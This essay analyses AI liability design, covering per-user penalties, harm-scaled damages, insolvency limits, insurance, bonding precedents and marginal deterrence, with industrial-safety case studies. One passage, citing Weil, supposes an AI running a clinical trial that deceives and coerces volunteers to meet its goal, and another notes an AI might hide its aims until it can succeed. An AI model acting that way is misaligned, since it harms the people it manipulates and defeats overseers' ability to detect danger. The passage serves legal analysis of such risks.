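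Age limits help only if they work and the restricted product is safer. Since August 2026, OpenAI has moved users it estimates to be under 18 into a restricted version of ChatGPT, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers for the nonprofit Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the chatbot reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent produced no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

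OpenAI replied that the alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Either way, a delay of hours is a weak defense, because a parent may link an account during a crisis.

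A developer could avoid the charge for teenagers by banning them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that this would leave them less prepared to use an important technology. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a single week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping teenagers as users, but a ban would still deprive them of these uses, and some would lie about their age to get around it. A penalty per exposed user doesn't account for the benefit to teenagers, and it may make a ban cheaper for the developer than a safer version that still has some of the flaw.

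Withdrawing a product from a state, as some companies did with features in Illinois because of BIPA, shifts the risk more than it reduces it. People in that state no longer use the product, which helps them only if it was doing more harm than good. Everyone else still has the same model, and an agent someone runs in Ohio can still damage a company in Illinois.

Keeping a strong model inside the company cuts the number of users from perhaps a billion to a few thousand employees. This protects the public from bad advice and from customers who would misuse the model, but it does not reduce the risk of theft or of accidents like those in the security tests. The company also loses users' warnings, such as the complaints that exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days. Of all the responses, this one produces the largest gap between the penalty, which falls almost to zero, and the remaining danger, which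 could still be catastrophic.

### Using counts to set duties

The EU AI Act takes user numbers into account but does not scale any duty or fine in proportion to them. It imposes extra duties, such as testing and reporting serious incidents, on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to Kierans and colleagues, the act identifies these models by their training computation, capabilities and place in the market. Authorities also consider how many people a violation affected when they set some of the act's fines.

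| Measure | Purpose in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations to train the model | creates a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk |
| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | creates a presumption of market impact, one of the criteria for designating other models |
| Number of people affected, and the damage they suffered | helps determine the size of a fine, below the act's ceilings |

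Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can apply it before a model has any users. Counting business users brings in models that are important because many companies rely on them. Article 99, which covers most of the act's fines, lists the number of people affected alongside the damage they suffered, so a violation that reached millions but hurt nobody does not have to lead to an enormous fine. The separate article on fines for general-purpose models lists the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, but not the number of people affected.

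Errors in counting users matter less when the count is used as a threshold than when it multiplies a penalty. If the threshold for required tests is 10,000 business users, a developer that has 60,000 and reports 40,000 still has to do the same tests. Only developers close to 10,000 can gain by underreporting. Under a per-user penalty, every miscounted user changes the amount owed, however many users the developer has.

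*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2024) criticizes the EU's approach as too complex and argues for relying more on liability. Its "liability matrix" assigns responsibility according to how often a company updates a system and where problems with its data come from.

| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Outside changes, such as new facts or privacy rules | developer | developer |
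| People who manipulate the system or its data | company that deploys it | both jointly |

A parking garage that reads license plates uses a system of the first kind. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should supply an update, but if a driver gets in with a fake plate, the garage's operator bears the loss. A chatbot that keeps learning from its users needs constant attention from both the developer and the company that offers it to the public, so the two would share liability when someone feeds it false data. They would also have to correct unlawful outputs quickly, and the developer could not transfer that duty by contract.

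"Deployment frequency" in this proposal does not depend on the number of users. A plate reader can scan millions of cars and still count as deployed once. The matrix determines who pays but not how much. It would still help with the clinic app, because joint liability would create one debt for the two companies to share instead of two charges for the same patients.

For models with published weights, Kretschmer and colleagues would hold the company that adapts the model liable first. This makes sense for a business that builds a product on the model, because it can count its users and fix the product. But when a criminal adapts the model to attack a hospital, the person liable first will probably be hard to find and unable to pay for the damage.

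## Whether a developer can pay for the largest losses

A large enough disaster could cause more damage than the developer of an AI model can pay for. A company with $20 billion in assets and insurance can pay at most $20 billion, whether its model causes $20 billion in losses or $2 trillion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that a company that can escape its debts through bankruptcy may find it worthwhile to take risks that could do enormous damage.

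### A ceiling that no legislature chose

A developer can pay at most A from its assets and insurance. Harm-scaled liability therefore costs it the smaller of L and A, and a reach-scaled penalty costs it the smaller of s × N and A. A legal cap of K can change what the developer pays only if K is below A.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. The table shows the cost of each program plus the expected loss, first for society and then for the developer, which is strictly liable but can't lose more than its $5 billion.

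| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for society | Total for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but the basic one costs the developer least, even though it leaves ten times as much risk. If the developer had $200 billion, the last two columns would be identical.

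Damage beyond the developer's assets also adds nothing to its financial loss. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to give up the extra profit.

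A negligence rule can improve these choices because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts regard the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer's total cost is the $50 million it spends on that program, compared with $60 million for the basic program. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. Company lawyers can also argue more persuasively for good safety practices if those practices might save the company from bankruptcy.

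This advantage has a limit. If courts require the comprehensive program, the developer will still choose the basic one, since it won't spend $200 million to avoid an expected bill of at most $100 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programs, but on these figures the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced one.

### A million accidents in one day

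A shared model makes it more likely that losses will exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose two companies each have $20 billion and a million customers. The first sells machines that fail independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $1 million accident. It can expect about 1,000 accidents a year, with a total cost that is nearly always between $900 million and $1.1 billion. Because it can pay every victim, each accident it prevents saves it $1 million in damages.

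The second company uses one AI model for all its customers. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flaw in the model causes a $1 million accident for every customer. The expected loss is again $1 billion a year, but it comes as a single loss of $1 trillion, possibly after centuries without any. The company could pay only 2 percent of that loss, so its expected liability is $20 million a year, one-fiftieth of the first company's.

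Few real failures would injure every user, but smaller losses can also exceed what a developer can pay. If a flaw costs an average of $200 per user, the total reaches $20 billion at 100 million users, which is all the developer has. Each user after that adds to the potential harm but not to what the developer can lose. At 1 billion users the loss is $200 billion, and the developer has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent it. Harm-scaled liability therefore stops giving the developer a reason to take more care as its user base grows, and a larger penalty per user would not help because the company has no more money to pay it.

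Insurers also hold far less money than they could owe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, roughly estimates that American property and casualty insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion in cover. Their surplus is about $1.1 trillion, or 2 to 4 percent of that, which is enough only if few customers claim the full amount at once.

### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

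The best evidence that limited assets make companies careless comes from oil and gas. When a well runs dry, its owner should plug it to prevent leaks. A small producer can instead keep the revenue, go out of business and leave the state with an "orphan" well. In 2001 Texas passed a law to stop this. It made every producer post a bond, usually a promise by an insurer or similar firm to pay if the producer doesn't. The American Economic Association notes that insurers set the price based on a company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. Producers with little money and a poor record therefore had to change the most.

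Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered start to compare producers' output in the same month, between those that already needed a bond and similar ones that didn't yet. From March 2002, each producer had to post a bond when it next renewed its annual license. A company with a March renewal therefore needed a bond eleven months before one with a February renewal. The state had assigned the renewal months, and producers couldn't change them.

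The table gives the main results from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. A lease is the right to drill on a piece of land, and a blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of producers leaving the industry that year | up 5 to 6 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | down about 5% |
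| Orphan wells per lease, among producers that closed | down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | down about 23% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | down 69% |

Small producers accounted for most of the departures. In the first year of the rule, 28 percent of the smallest fifth left the industry, compared with 7 percent of the largest fifth. The number of wells orphaned by closing producers fell from about 16 a month to about 3. According to the American Economic Association, large drillers' violations hardly changed. Most of the departing producers' output moved to larger companies with better environmental records, so the rule worked partly by changing who drilled.

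The results on departures and output are the most convincing, because the state assigned the renewal months. The figures for violations and blowouts come from comparing Texas before and after it passed the law, so something else could have caused part of the change. Boomhower found that other Texas rule changes in those years were mainly procedural, and that blowouts still fell by 51 percent relative to the trend in neighboring Louisiana.

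Four in five of these Texas drillers had revenue of less than about $1.05 million a year, so an ordinary cleanup could bankrupt them. A large AI developer can easily pay for a $100 million accident and has good reason to prevent it. It resembles a small driller only when the possible loss is many times its assets.

Bonds can also exclude careful companies, because a small firm that can't find a guarantor may have to deposit the whole sum in cash. *Effects of Stricter Environmental Regulations on Resource Development* found that North Dakota's increase in bond requirements had no measurable effect on the overall pace of drilling and production, but that smaller operators produced less and left. A similar rule for AI might leave the market to a few large developers.

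A bond also has to be large enough to cover the losses. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that Texas holds $565 million in bonds, while plugging and cleaning up its wells could cost $37.9 billion. Costs can also rise above the amount of a bond over time. Plugging an orphan well in Texas cost an average of $23,807 in 2016 and $55,629 in 2026, according to the energy research group IEEFA. An AI developer's possible losses could grow much faster, because its user base and its models' abilities can both increase within a year.

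### Moving the risk to a company with less to lose

A company can also sell a risky asset to someone who will never pay for the damage. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas wells often change owners, especially wells that earn little, and that these tend to go to companies with less revenue. The transferred wells then produce about as much as similar wells that kept their owners, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

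An AI developer could do something similar by putting a dangerous product into a subsidiary with few assets. The parent company would collect the profits but could usually lose no more than the subsidiary was worth. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies how this protection affects pollution. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, often long after a plant has closed. Some regional courts used to make a parent pay for an insolvent subsidiary it had been able to control, while others required more direct involvement. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court set a narrow national rule, under which a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly ran the subsidiary's plant.

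The ruling gave new protection to parents in some regions and changed little in others. Akey and Appel studied 6,953 parent companies and compared plants in the two groups of regions, including plants with the same parent. Over the next five years, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parents had gained protection. Those plants also made 15 to 17 percent fewer production changes aimed at reducing pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from weaker prevention. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter.

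The effect is much smaller than in Texas, but these were mostly established companies with other reasons to control pollution. The finding suggests that a law requiring AI developers to hold assets or insurance should also apply to parent companies, or set the same requirement for every subsidiary that releases a powerful model.

### Charging for a disaster that nearly happened

Making parent companies pay doesn't help if the whole corporate group has too little money to cover the loss. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay compensation for the harm and punitive damages for the risk.

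Weil's example is an AI system that manages a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill and sue. Their losses are small enough for the company to pay. But the system has revealed that it will deceive and coerce people to reach a goal, and a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do far more damage.

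Weil's reasoning implies that the punitive damages for each near miss should equal the part of a disaster's cost that the developer couldn't pay, divided by the number of near misses expected per disaster.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the developer could pay $20 billion, and there are 100 near misses for every disaster. That leaves $980 billion unpaid, so the developer should pay $9.8 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, on top of compensation. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, the unpaid part has an expected cost of $98 million a year. Near misses are 100 times as likely, so the expected punitive damages are also $98 million a year. The developer then has the same reason to reduce the risk as if it could pay the full $1 trillion.

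The proposal fails if near misses are rare. With only 10 for every disaster, the developer should pay $98 billion for each, which it couldn't afford either. Weil acknowledges this and suggests that if such warnings turn out to be unlikely, regulators may have to approve models before release, as they do drugs. The most worrying systems might give the fewest warnings, because an AI that hides its aims until it can succeed may never cause a small harm first.

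Someone also has to notice the near miss and sue. The victims may not know about an intrusion until the developer tells them, as in Anthropic's security tests. A developer that expected to pay $9.8 billion if it reported such an incident would be strongly tempted to keep quiet.

Courts would struggle to set the amount, because nobody can observe how many near misses occur per disaster until a disaster has happened. A court that assumes 100 when the true number is 1,000 will charge ten times too much. Weil hopes that technical researchers can develop ways to estimate these risks, but at present a judge would have to choose between experts whose estimates might differ by far more than a factor of ten.

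The Constitution also limits punitive damages. If the trial volunteers lost $10 million, punitive damages of $9.8 billion would be 980 times their compensation, far above the single-digit multiples that the Supreme Court generally allows. A legislature might avoid that limit by charging an annual fee for risky models, but it would still have to estimate the risk.

### Charging more than the harm for ordinary accidents

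Courts can measure ordinary accidents much more easily than near misses. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) use an economic model to ask whether higher liability for ordinary accidents can make up for liability that a company will never pay after a disaster. They consider products such as self-driving cars, where the AI and a human user share control and either can cause accidents that injure other people. The AI may also create a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. The company decides how much control to give the AI and how much to spend on research to make it safer.

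In this model, making the company pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society, even if it reduces research, because the company then gives the AI less control. A well-designed rule can lead the company to give the AI the right amount of control and do the right amount of research when that research reduces the AI's risks in general, but it can't produce a fully efficient result when the research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk.

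An invented example, much simpler than their model, suggests why. Suppose each mile of self-driving causes an expected loss of 10 cents from ordinary accidents and 5 cents from a disaster that the company could never pay for. If the law charges one and a half times the ordinary loss, the company pays 15 cents a mile and will use self-driving only where it is worth at least that much. The table shows what the company gains from two kinds of research.

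| Research | Ordinary loss per mile | Disaster loss per mile | Saving for society | Saving for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 cents | 5 cents | none | none |
| Halves both risks | 5 cents | 2.5 cents | 7.5 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Cuts only the disaster risk | 10 cents | 1 cent | 4 cents | none |

The surcharge gives the company the right incentive to do general safety research, but the company gains nothing from preventing the disaster itself. A regulator could do better by requiring that research, provided it could tell whether the company was doing it properly.

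The result also depends on ordinary and extreme risks growing together as the AI gets more control. That seems plausible for a car, because both kinds of failure become more likely the more it drives itself. It is less plausible for a chatbot that gives millions of people slightly bad advice but could never cause a disaster. A surcharge on that chatbot's ordinary mistakes would discourage a useful product for little benefit.

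### What insurers could add

Insurance can make a developer pay each year for the risk of losses larger than its assets. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss. Without insurance, it can lose only its $2 billion, so halving the risk reduces its expected annual liability from $20 million to $10 million. If the law requires it to insure for the full $20 billion, an accurate annual premium would be at least $200 million, and halving the risk would save it $100 million. The law has to require the insurance because a company has little reason to buy cover for losses it would never pay.

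This works only if the premium reflects how careful the developer is. Otherwise insurance gives the developer less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examines when insurers do more good than harm. American car insurers jointly paid for a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But in other industries, insurers have set prices too low to win customers or have encouraged clients to hide information. Trout expects the greatest benefit from insuring rare, very large accidents that injure people who are not customers, because they can't put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere.

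Trout also asks which AI companies could pay $20 billion, which is about the most insurance that any company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but many startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. These judgments use figures from mid-2025, which are out of date for companies that grow so quickly. A high valuation also doesn't guarantee that a startup could pay after a disaster, because much of its value lies in its algorithms, reputation and staff, and victims can't collect from employees who have left for a rival.

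Trout concludes that overconfident founders and the race for market share are bigger problems for the industry than limited assets. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That may be right for a $20 billion accident, but Trout chose the figure because insurers could cover it, and the disasters in Ramakrishnan's examples cost ten to 250 times as much. Even the largest technology companies might be unable to pay for the worst of those.

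Trout would require major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, because it would still bear the risk itself. Like the nuclear industry's pool, a mutual would give its members a reason to check one another's safety. But a mutual with $20 billion could pay only a tenth of a $200 billion loss.

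### What insurance policies leave out

Most existing policies would pay little after an AI catastrophe. But Trout reported in 2025 that brokers generally expected ordinary business policies to cover most AI problems seen so far, such as chatbots' false statements and copyright violations. Few policies mentioned AI, but courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favor. Insurers have responded by adding more AI exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, planned new exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

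The following exclusions are almost universal, and they cover several of the disasters that people fear most from AI:

- war-like acts
- nuclear or radiological harm
- failure of critical infrastructure

Policies also limit the payment for each claim, and one mistake can count as a single claim however many people it injures. In Trout's example, a data breach at a company with a $5 million limit per claim affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million in total. If an insurer treated the faulty chatbot update the same way, a developer with that limit would receive $5 million toward the $100 million in injuries. The same flaw in 50 unrelated products could have produced 50 claims, each with its own limit.

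### Who pays for the extra insurance

Even when insurance is available, more of it may not help the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many injured people already have health insurance or other cover for the same loss. If AI companies become strictly liable, they will buy more liability insurance and pass the cost on to customers, who will then pay twice to insure against the same injury.

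Suppose strict liability adds $8 a year to the price of a chatbot and reduces each user's expected injury costs by $5 a year by making the chatbot safer. Each user is $3 a year worse off, even though there are fewer accidents. On this view, strict liability is worth having only if the improvement in safety is worth more than the extra cost of insurance.

Geistfeld's argument is a good reason for caution about liability for ordinary injuries to customers. Health insurers can sometimes reclaim their costs from a patient's award, which reduces the duplication, but the legal expenses remain. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe that injures people who never used the product, because they don't pay its higher price and their own insurance may not cover losses on that scale.

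### When liability makes a developer more reckless

Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". It discourages companies from looking for risks and can make a company close to bankruptcy take larger ones.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion expects to lose a $15 billion lawsuit in two years. If it acts cautiously until then, its owners will be left with nothing. Instead, it could rush out a new model that has a 30 percent chance of earning $10 billion and a 70 percent chance of earning nothing and causing $5 billion in new damage. If the gamble succeeds, the company can pay the judgment and keep $5 billion. If it fails, the owners are no worse off than if the company had been cautious. The launch is worth $1.5 billion to them on average, although its expected earnings of $3 billion are less than the $3.5 billion in expected damage.

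Negligence reduces this temptation somewhat, since the developer may win the first case, and reckless behavior in the meantime could turn the jury against it. Ramakrishnan also suggests several changes that legislatures could consider:

- extra damages if a developer fails to find and disclose an incident, or to hire independent evaluators
- personal liability for officers and directors after a catastrophe if the company had no such evaluators
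- penalties, or personal liability, for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used, if it would probably have prevented the catastrophe

Personal liability could work where corporate liability fails, because executives would still have their own money to lose after the company ran out. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough, and argues that developers should have a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and that independent experts or officials should have the power to check their work. In 2024 Ramakrishnan thought detailed regulation might be premature and preferred to rely on tort law, but changed position as highly dangerous capabilities began to emerge.

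Weil is more skeptical of regulation because AI safety is an unsolved technical problem and developers understand their systems better than regulators do. That is a strong objection to a fixed list of safety techniques. It applies less to a duty to investigate, which doesn't require the regulator to know the answer beforehand.

A regulator can also use penalties that a developer can afford. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion saves $145 million by choosing the basic safety program over the comprehensive one. If inspectors are sure to notice, a penalty of slightly more than $145 million for skipping the comprehensive program would change its decision. The developer could easily pay that penalty, and the state could collect it before anyone was hurt.

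## Which rule steers effort toward rare severe failures

The liability rule affects which failures developers try to prevent, as well as how much they spend in total. Suppose an AI model has 100 million users and two possible defects. Defect A makes the model's answers long-winded, which wastes about 20 cents' worth of each user's time. Defect B is a security hole through which criminals could steal an average of $20,000 from each of a million users.

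| | Defect A (wasted time) | Defect B (stolen savings) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening in a year | 50% | 1% |
| Total loss if it happens | $20 million | $20 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $200 million |
| Yearly cost of preventing it | $20 million | $100 million |

Preventing A would cost twice the expected loss and preventing B would cost half of it, so the developer should prevent only B.

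The next table shows what a developer would do under different rules if it considered only its own costs and could pay whatever it owed. The last column adds the cost of prevention to the expected losses from any defect the developer leaves in place. It excludes penalties and damages because they only transfer money between parties.

| Rule | Expected payment for leaving A | Expected payment for leaving B | Developer prevents | Yearly cost to society |
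|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | neither | $210 million |
| $50 per exposed user | $2.5 billion | $50 million | A only | $220 million |
| $150 per exposed user | $7.5 billion | $150 million | both | $120 million |
| All harm | $10 million | $200 million | B only | $110 million |
| Harm up to a $1 billion cap | $10 million | $10 million | neither | $210 million |

The $50 penalty gives the worst result. The developer spends $20 million fixing wordy answers and leaves the security hole open, so society is $10 million a year worse off than with no liability.

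If q is the chance of a defect, x the cost of preventing it, s the penalty per exposed user and N the number of users, the developer prevents the defect when

q × s × N > x.

The size of the loss does not appear in this formula. Any penalty above 40 cents per user makes the developer prevent A, but it takes $100 per user to make it prevent B, so no single amount leads it to prevent only B.

A penalty of $150 comes close to the best result because needlessly preventing A costs society only $10 million. But a popular product has many small flaws. Preventing ten like A would cancel out the benefit of preventing B. With 40, the developer would spend $800 million a year to prevent $400 million in losses.

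The capped rule fails for a different reason. Since the chance of B is only 1 percent, the developer will spend $100 million to prevent B only if it stands to lose at least $10 billion. The cap on liability for harm and the developer's combined assets and insurance would each have to be at least that high.

### When few people claim a small loss

Liability for harm works less well when a defect causes small losses to many users and is cheap to fix, because few users may claim. Suppose a defect has a 50 percent chance each year of costing 100 million users 20 cents each, an expected loss of $10 million. A $5 million fix would be worthwhile. But if only 10 percent of users claimed, the developer would pay $2 million if the defect occurred, an expected cost of $1 million a year, so it would not make the fix.

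A fixed award of $2 per claimant solves this. Ten million claimants would receive $20 million, which equals the total harm. The expected cost of leaving A in place would rise to $10 million. The award barely affects the choice about B, because even if 10 million people claimed $2 each over the security hole, the expected payment would rise by only $200,000.

But the $2 has to be a good estimate. Craswell distinguishes between multiplying the harm in each case and charging a constant fine based on average harm, and finds that the best constant fine can be higher or lower than the usual formula gives. In this example, a developer that cut the wasted time in half would still owe $2 to everyone who claimed. But if the improvement led most users not to claim, the developer would save far more than the harm it had prevented.

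### When the possible loss outgrows the company

Now suppose the developer has $15 billion in assets and no insurance. It could pay 75 percent of the losses from B, so its expected payment is $150 million, which still gives it a reason to spend $100 million on prevention.

If the number of users and the harm both double, B would cause losses of $40 billion, and the developer could pay only 37.5 percent of them. Society's expected loss rises to $400 million a year, but the developer's expected payment stays at $150 million. If the larger service needed more security work, raising the cost of preventing B to $180 million, the developer would refuse to pay for it, even though prevention would save society more than twice that amount.

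### Keeping a reason to avoid the worse wrong

Equal penalties for small and grave wrongs remove the reason to avoid the grave ones. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars, and so might as well steal $5,000. Economists call the extra discouragement from a larger penalty marginal deterrence.

The choice of liability rule matters when an AI developer can make a failure milder without making it less likely. Suppose a $60 million redesign would limit each theft through the security hole to $2,000. The chance of a theft stays at 1 percent, but the total loss falls from $20 billion to $2 billion, which saves society an average of $180 million a year. Under full liability for harm, the developer saves the same amount, so it makes the change. A penalty of $50 per exposed user gives it no reason to make the change,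 because the same 100 million people are exposed either way. A $1 billion cap on liability doesn't either, because even the smaller loss exceeds the cap.

High penalties for trivial failures can also remove the financial deterrent against severe ones. At $50 per exposed user, the developer would owe $5 billion for wordy answers alone. If that was all the money it had, it would have none left to lose when the security hole caused a disaster in the same year.

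Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that marginal deterrence arises naturally when the expected penalty equals the harm. If each gallon of waste in a lake does $100 of damage, a polluter that expects to pay $500 for five gallons and $100 for one has an incentive to dump less that matches the harm avoided. But they note that, to keep penalties rising steeply, the law may have to set those for minor wrongs so low that some people commit them anyway.

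Two theoretical papers support accepting that drawback. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, consider an authority that monitors all acts at the same rate but can vary how often it prosecutes and how severely it punishes. They find that the expected penalty for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* reaches a similar result when the same effort detects many kinds of violation, as with a police officer on patrol. Penalties should then be low for small harms and rise with severity.

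An office that receives reports of every kind of AI failure would be in a similar position to that officer. It would make sense for the law to ignore flaws that cause less than some minimum loss, such as odd spelling, even if they reach a billion people.

American criminal sentences do follow this pattern. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* uses 50 years of data on prison inmates from across the country and finds that penalties rise with the seriousness of the offense. This is evidence of how the law sets penalties, but it doesn't establish how strongly offenders respond to the difference.

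### One team, two jobs

The calculations so far treat each defect as a separate decision for the developer. In practice, the same engineers may have to choose which defects to work on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how pay affects such a choice, using the debate over whether schools should pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

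In a simplified version of their model, a worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The employer pays a₁ and a₂ for each unit of effort, and the cost to the worker, C, depends only on total effort. The worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so the worker spends it on the one that pays more. If the employer can't measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and raising a₁ draws effort away from the second task. If workers will do both tasks reasonably well for a fixed wage, that wage can be better than a bonus for the easily measured task. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentive should be for any other task that competes for the worker's time.

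Suppose the developer's engineers have time to prevent only one defect this year. Each dollar of penalty per exposed user adds $50 million a year to the value of preventing A and only $1 million to the value of preventing B, so they will choose A however high the penalty is.

With a penalty per exposed user added to full liability for harm, the team will start with B only if the penalty is less than about $2.24 per user, after accounting for the cost of prevention. At $5, preventing A is worth $240 million to the developer and preventing B only $105 million, so the team would again start with A, the trivial defect. A surcharge on ordinary accidents, which can help in Chen and Hua's model, would have the same drawback here because A and B have separate causes.

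Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, with strong performance incentives only for the first. An AI company could likewise have one team for common complaints and another, with its own budget, for severe failures. Complaint numbers could then affect the first team's bonuses without drawing anyone away from fixing the security hole.

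### What happened when companies rewarded low injury rates

Industrial safety is a good test of the theory because companies can count minor injuries every month but may go decades without an explosion. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a bonus plan at the refinery that weighted "cost leadership" at 50 percent and safety at 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004, the plan's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excludes deaths.

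Most recordable injuries come from ordinary accidents such as falls. Preventing explosions depends on what the industry calls process safety, which includes inspecting equipment and testing relief valves. After the refinery had more than 80 oil or gas leaks in 2000 and 2001, a 2002 study for BP warned of a possible major accident there, although it found the refinery's personal safety record excellent. In 2004, a program to improve workers' behavior produced 48,000 safety observations, but these typically did not cover process safety. By the end of that year, managers had completed only a third of the actions called for in process safety investigations.

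An independent panel on BP's refineries found that BP had greatly improved its injury rates before the Texas City explosion but had not emphasized process safety (CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*). Contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their low injury rate when the Texas City refinery exploded, according to Insurance Journal. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, executives had flown to the oil rig partly to praise its crew for having no injuries that led to missed work.

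The refinery's maintenance spending fell 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, so managers short of money might have neglected old equipment under any bonus plan. Still, the plan gave them a financial reason to reduce minor injuries and almost none to prevent an explosion.

Regulators can also neglect rare, severe failures. According to an investigator cited in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007), the federal workplace safety agency concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which reduced its attention to rarer catastrophes. The agency had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. An AI regulator that set its priorities by the number of exposed users could similarly overlook a dangerous system with few customers.

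Low injury rates might still be useful if they went along with fewer deaths. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, using 17 years of data from construction companies, and found no discernible link. The rate counts a cut that needs four stitches the same as a death, and leaves out near misses that could have killed someone. According to ENR, a construction magazine, the industry's injury rate had fallen over a decade without a matching fall in its death rate. Deaths are rare enough that a weak link would be hard to detect, but the findings give little support to the idea that preventing common small accidents will also prevent severe ones.

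### Better scores on the test, worse care off it

Car makers responded quickly to a new crash test, but mostly on the side of the car the test covered. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier. Manufacturers redesigned 97 models, and almost three-quarters then earned the top rating, "good". For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers took seven small SUVs with that rating and crashed the passenger's side instead. Only one performed well enough for a "good" rating. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches farther into the cabin than it had on the driver's side.

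Regulators or testers in countries where the driver sits on the right already used an older crash test on that side, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to protect both front seats. When the institute ran this test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, both did well. After the institute began rating the passenger's side in the newer test too, virtually every car eventually earned "good" ratings on both sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*.

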